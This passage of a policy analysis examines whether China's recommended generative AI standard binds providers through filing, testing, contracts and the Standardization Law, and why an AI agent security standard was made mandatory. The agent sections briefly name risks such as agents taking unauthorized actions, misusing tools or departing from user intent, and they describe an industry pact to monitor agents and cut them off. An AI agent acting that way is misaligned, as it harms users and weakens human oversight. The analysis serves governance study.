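3. The provincial office reviews the material and tests the model. If the model fails, the provider changes the material or the model and resubmits.
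4. The CAC conducts a second review and technical evaluation. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to start the filing again.

In its guide, Guangzhou asks for test accounts both with and without the provider's extra moderation, which would let officials see the raw output that the standard's 90 percent limit covers. The keywords and test questions also match Appendix B. The guide never names the standard, so officials may be using their own questions and pass marks. Still, it is hard to see what other national text would have led Guangzhou to request this set of materials.

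Evaluators are the second route by which a recommended standard can bind providers, but here too the documentation is incomplete. In September 2026 Shanghai's information security testing center launched a public platform for testing generative AI, with guidance from the city's cyberspace office. According to the announcement on Shanghai Observer (2026), one module tests models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, and another checks labels. The announcement names GB 45438-2025 as the basis for the label checks but gives no standard for the model tests.

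Contracts could bind a provider more directly. If a customer writes GB/T 45654-2025 into a contract or tender, the provider is contractually obliged to conform, even though the standard is only recommended. It is unclear how often customers do this. They have a reason to care about filing, because the CAC tells public apps to display the name and filing or registration number of the AI service they use. A company building such an app on someone else's model will find a filed model much easier to use.

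Finally, a recommended standard can bind a provider through the Standardization Law. Article 27 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's 2017 text requires companies to publish the numbers and titles of the standards they implement, and their products and services must then meet those standards. A provider that declares GB/T 45654-2025 must therefore comply with it, and faces civil liability under Article 36 if it doesn't.

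A provider can avoid the duty to meet a recommended standard by declaring a different one, including its own. If it declares nothing, Article 38 of the Standardization Law provides for an order to correct the omission and a public notice, but no fine. Civil liability also requires someone to bring a claim, and a user would struggle to prove what loss resulted from a model scoring 88 percent instead of 90.

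### Is the standard mandatory in practice?

Geopolitechs makes the best case that a document without legal force can bind providers in practice, using TC260-003 as its example. It distinguishes documents in which industry promotes good practice from documents that regulators back, which companies widely follow even when the law doesn't require it. It places TC260-003 in the second category because it was the only official text at the time with any detail on how to do the assessment that the Interim Measures required. CSET's introduction to its translation of TC260-003 also describes the document's processes as ones that Chinese AI companies "must adopt".

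Apps without official approval can be removed from app stores. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. This was before the first draft of the standard, so it is evidence of the pressure on providers to get permits. Through filing, that pressure later became a reason to follow the standard.

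Jia Kai, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is listed among the main drafters of both TC260-003 and the national standard. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia writes that TC260-003 is not mandatory and that its effect depends on how regulators, companies and evaluators use it. Jia wants them to treat it as a starting point for learning and warns against applying it rigidly. TC260-003 itself allowed a provider that failed a requirement to explain that another measure achieved the same effect, or to describe its plan to comply later, in which case the overall conclusion of its assessment report would be "partially met".

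CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter clauses of the final standard, given fierce competition and the rapid release of new models in China. The clauses on training data seem especially hard to enforce. An official with a test account can count bad answers in an afternoon, but would have to go through the company's records to check whether everyone whose data went into a training set gave consent.

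Filings of generative AI services rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, just after the standard took effect. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025, 446 of them filed that year, and the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts it at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. The standard clearly didn't block new services. Either most providers can meet it or officials don't insist on all of it, and the filing numbers don't show which.

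Refusals would be more informative, but the CAC's notices list only approvals. The process also seems designed to help applicants pass. Under the Guangzhou guide, a provider that fails the provincial review can fix the problems and try again. One-on-one guidance in Beijing has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by February 2026. A model that failed three times before passing would look the same in the public list as one that passed on its first attempt. Detailed accounts from providers of which thresholds officials applied would help most, but they are missing.

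Enforcement totals are similarly limited because they don't show how many products, if any, fell short of the standard. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) noted in July that the first phase of a CAC campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the 2,200 services and apps that had completed filing or registration by October, so most of the products were probably never on the official lists.

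The most useful evidence comes from police inspections of filed and registered AI services across China during 2026. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau found that most operators still put their protective resources into reducing wrong model output, and that they lacked verifiable control over output and over how data moved and was used (National Business Daily, 6 December 2026). This is roughly the pattern to expect if filing makes the output tests bind in practice while the requirements on data and internal management bind much less.

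The bureau also warned that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of security. It found companies that had bought security equipment they didn't use and adopted rules they didn't follow. The bureau said inspectors may treat a company's rules as evidence of mismanagement if the company can't show that it followed them.

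## Why are some AI requirements made mandatory and others not?

Mandatory standards are a small minority of China's national standards. Yicai (August 2026) reported that SAMR announced 338 standards that month, of which 15 were mandatory and 323 recommended. Qianlong (September 2026) reported that the September announcement covered 298 standards, of which 27 were mandatory and 271 recommended. Across both announcements, 42 of 636 standards were mandatory, or about 7 percent.

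Officials publish several totals for AI standards but don't divide them by category. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), China had nearly 200 "key" AI standards by August 2026 (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). More than 40 were national standards issued since the start of 2025 (Yicai, *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*, June 2026), and another 146 national projects were under way in July (Yicai, July 2026).

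At least two AI standards are mandatory, the labeling standard and a safety standard for automated driving systems. A third, on AI agents, is in preparation. There may be others, but even ten would be about 5 percent of MIIT's total.

Much of the difference comes from subject matter. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with three other agencies, divides AI standards into seven areas, one of which is safety and governance. Much of the rest covers terminology, chip interfaces, data formats and test methods. Recent examples include a performance test for AI servers and a grading scheme that helps buyers spot falsely advertised "smart" devices. It is hard to argue that national security depends on either. It is harder to explain why some security standards are mandatory and others are not.

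### The mandatory standard for agents

AI agents are a good test case because officials chose a mandatory standard while the technology was still new. In May 2026 the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) issued policy opinions on agents. The opinions define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously (quoted in Zhao Jingwu, 2026, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*).

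The government wants AI agents to spread quickly. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites a target of over 70 percent adoption for agents, new intelligent devices and similar applications by 2027. The official also warns of privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control, and promises clear "bottom lines and red lines". The opinions are a policy document, so the Standardization Law's ban on non-compliant products and services doesn't apply to them.

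Seven weeks later, in a notice dated 27 June 2026, SAC ordered 29 mandatory standards, most of which update safety rules for machinery. The first on the list is the agent standard, whose title translates as "Basic security requirements for agent applications" (plan number 20263116-Q-252). The CAC is in charge and TC260 does the committee work. The drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center. They have 18 months, the longest period for any project on the list, so the deadline is about the end of 2027.

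No draft of the agent standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. The most detailed description is in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026). It says the standard will cover agents offered to the public and turn broad "red lines" into requirements that a laboratory can test. It lists the main risks as leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and agents that depart from the user's intent. The article also praises China Mobile's technical strength at some length, so it isn't a neutral account.

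### What already applies to agents

On 1 July, four days after SAC's notice, TC260 issued a practice guide on deploying and using agents. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes it as support for individuals and organizations that assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents. Practice guides are non-binding, although MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) says this one "requires" agents to pass a security assessment before use.

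TC260 then took comments on a second guide from 29 July to 12 August (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The guide covers how agents interact with one another and with external tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

A separate series, GB/Z 185-2026, deals with connecting agents from different companies. Its seven parts are national guidance documents on topics including identity codes, discovery and tool use (紫牛新闻, *首个智能体互联国家标准发布，360深度参与标准制定*, 2026). In November, 20 organizations including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba launched a voluntary pact on agents (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). Its eight commitments include monitoring agents and cutting them off when they behave abnormally.

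| Document | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions on agents | May | Government policy |
| Mandatory security standard | Ordered 27 June | GB, no published draft |
| Guide to deployment and use | 1 July | Non-binding practice guide |
| GB/Z 185-2026 on connecting agents | Announced by early July | National guidance document |
| Guide to agent interaction | Comments closed 12 August | Draft practice guide |
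| Industry pact | November | Voluntary |

Some agents also fall under the filing rules. The law firm Reed Smith says companies must file AI products they provide to external users, with possible penalties including fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), shutdown orders, and the loss of business licenses. Zhao describes a new national informatization plan that calls for better assessment and filing of agents. Officials could therefore have written a recommended standard and enforced it through filing, as they appear to do for chatbots.

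### Do the legal grounds explain the choice?

Article 10 of the Standardization Law lists the grounds for a mandatory standard, which range from protecting life to the needs of social management. Automated driving easily fits these grounds. The mandatory standard announced in August governs how companies design, develop and test automated driving systems. Yicai reports that its stated purpose is to prevent crashes caused by system failures or misjudgments and to reduce casualties.

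Inspectors can also examine a car before it goes on sale, whereas an agent has no physical form and can change whenever its provider updates the model. But the labeling standard is mandatory even though it doesn't govern a physical product, so physical danger can't be a condition for making a standard mandatory. The labeling standard presumably qualifies because it serves a need of social management. The natural grounds for a mandatory standard on agents are protecting property and national security, since an agent with access to a user's accounts could spend money or leak data.

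The generative AI standard would also qualify as mandatory under Article 10, because it tests for separatism and incitement to subversion, which the Chinese state treats as national security matters. Article 10 therefore doesn't explain why this standard is only recommended, though it does explain why a performance test for servers is.

Other recent projects show how broadly officials can interpret the grounds for mandatory standards. In a notice of 30 July 2026, SAC ordered mandatory standards on the security of smart toys and on classifying online abuse, both under the CAC and TC260. The June list includes one on how online marketplaces check and display sellers' credentials. The CAC seems willing to use mandatory standards where it thinks they suit the problem.

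### Testing, filing and the need for a common format

A more convincing explanation is that some requirements work better as a legal minimum. Under SAMR's rules, every technical requirement in a GB must be verifiable. An inspector can measure the height of a label or read a metadata field. Compliance with the generative AI standard is harder to check because a model's score depends on questions its provider writes.

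Making that standard mandatory would also create an awkward legal threshold. A chatbot with 89 percent acceptable answers would be unlawful under the Standardization Law, while one with 91 percent would comply with the standard and still produce content that the Interim Measures ban. This explanation is an inference, and officials may have had other reasons for not making the standard mandatory. They also had less need for a GB because filing already let them stop a provider from launching.

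Filing may suit agents less well because it applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and an agent that books flights or reorganizes a company's files might do neither. People's Posts and Telecommunications News argues that the risk has moved from what AI outputs to what it does, and expects the mandatory standard to provide a basis for supervision, testing and market access. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 describes a similar shift from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". A GB can cover any agent within its scope, whether or not the provider has to file. However, Reed Smith's advice suggests that regulators already interpret the filing duty broadly, so it may cover more agents than its wording implies.

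A mandatory rule also suits labels because a platform can read a generator's metadata only if both use the same format, and a generator gains little by labeling its own output. Agents from different companies also need common formats, yet GB/Z 185-2026 is only guidance, probably because companies have a commercial reason to connect their agents.

### Is the technology too new, or the procedure too slow?

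Technological maturity does not seem to explain why officials chose agents for mandatory standards. Zhao writes that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labor are still unsettled. Ao Li, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told Science and Technology Daily in November that connections between agents on different platforms were still undergoing technical verification.

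Ao was talking about connecting agents, which officials left to guidance documents. Maturity may therefore affect which requirements become mandatory without determining whether a whole technology is subject to mandatory rules. For example, a rule that users must be able to stop an agent could still apply after several design changes, while a detailed communication protocol might be outdated within a year.

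Zhao also describes a reason a new technology can need a minimum standard before its design has settled. An agent can scan for vulnerabilities, guess passwords and write phishing emails without getting tired, while defenders still rely on human labor.

Speed explains the use of practice guides better than it explains the choice between a GB and a GB/T. SAC gave the agent standard 18 months, the same as the normal limit for a GB/T. Practice guides are much faster. On 31 March 2026, TC260 opened comments on a draft guide for "OpenClaw-type" agents, named after an open-source agent (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*, 2026). The July guide has nearly the same title, so it probably grew out of that draft. If it did, TC260 took only three months from public comment to publication.

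A practice guide can also cover details that change too often for a GB, as TC260's labeling guides do. The agent standard may well follow the same pattern, with a short list of mandatory minimum requirements and separate guides for particular kinds of agents.

### Cost and foreign trade

The CAC left watermarks optional partly because of cost, but the labeling standard stayed mandatory, so cost affected what the standard requires more than whether it is mandatory. For agents, People's Posts and Telecommunications News promises "reasonable" room for innovation but doesn't estimate the cost of compliance.

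The timetable is fairly lenient for companies. The 70 percent adoption target is for 2027, and the drafters' deadline is around the end of that year. SAC must then approve the standard, and companies will probably get time to prepare, as they did for labeling. Agents could be very widely used before the standard applies to them.

Trade rules may give officials a reason to prefer a GB/T, because notifying other World Trade Organization members of a GB invites foreign comments and complaints. The agreement that requires notification covers products, so it less clearly applies to an online agent than to a car. The official accounts of the three AI cases do not show that officials chose a category to avoid notification.

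For agents, the evidence points slightly the other way. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 projects in the June notice for which SAC ordered an English version. People's Posts and Telecommunications News presents the project as a way to export Chinese ideas on governance and gain influence over international rules. If the government has that aim, it would want foreigners to read the standard.

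### Is guidance a trial run for mandatory rules?

A recommended standard can become mandatory within a few years. The June notice includes a mandatory standard for orthotics services (fitting braces and similar devices) to replace the recommended GB/T 44421-2024. The drafters have 12 months to complete it.

The AI cases follow less regular paths. Officials went straight from a draft practice guide to a GB for labels. TC260-003 became a GB/T, and neither of SAC's summer notices includes a project to make that GB/T mandatory.

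SAC ordered the mandatory standard for agents before TC260 had finished its first practice guide on using them, so SAC can't have treated the guide as a trial and based its decision on the results. The guide can still give the standard's drafters useful experience. In a January 2026 draft guide on AI applications, TC260's secretariat describes practice guides as documents that publicize standards and offer practical guidance, not as trials.

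Widely used standards don't necessarily become mandatory either. Regulators widely rely on the privacy standard GB/T 35273, yet the draft revision of June 2026 would keep it recommended. Regulators may see little to gain from making a GB/T mandatory if they already get companies to follow it.
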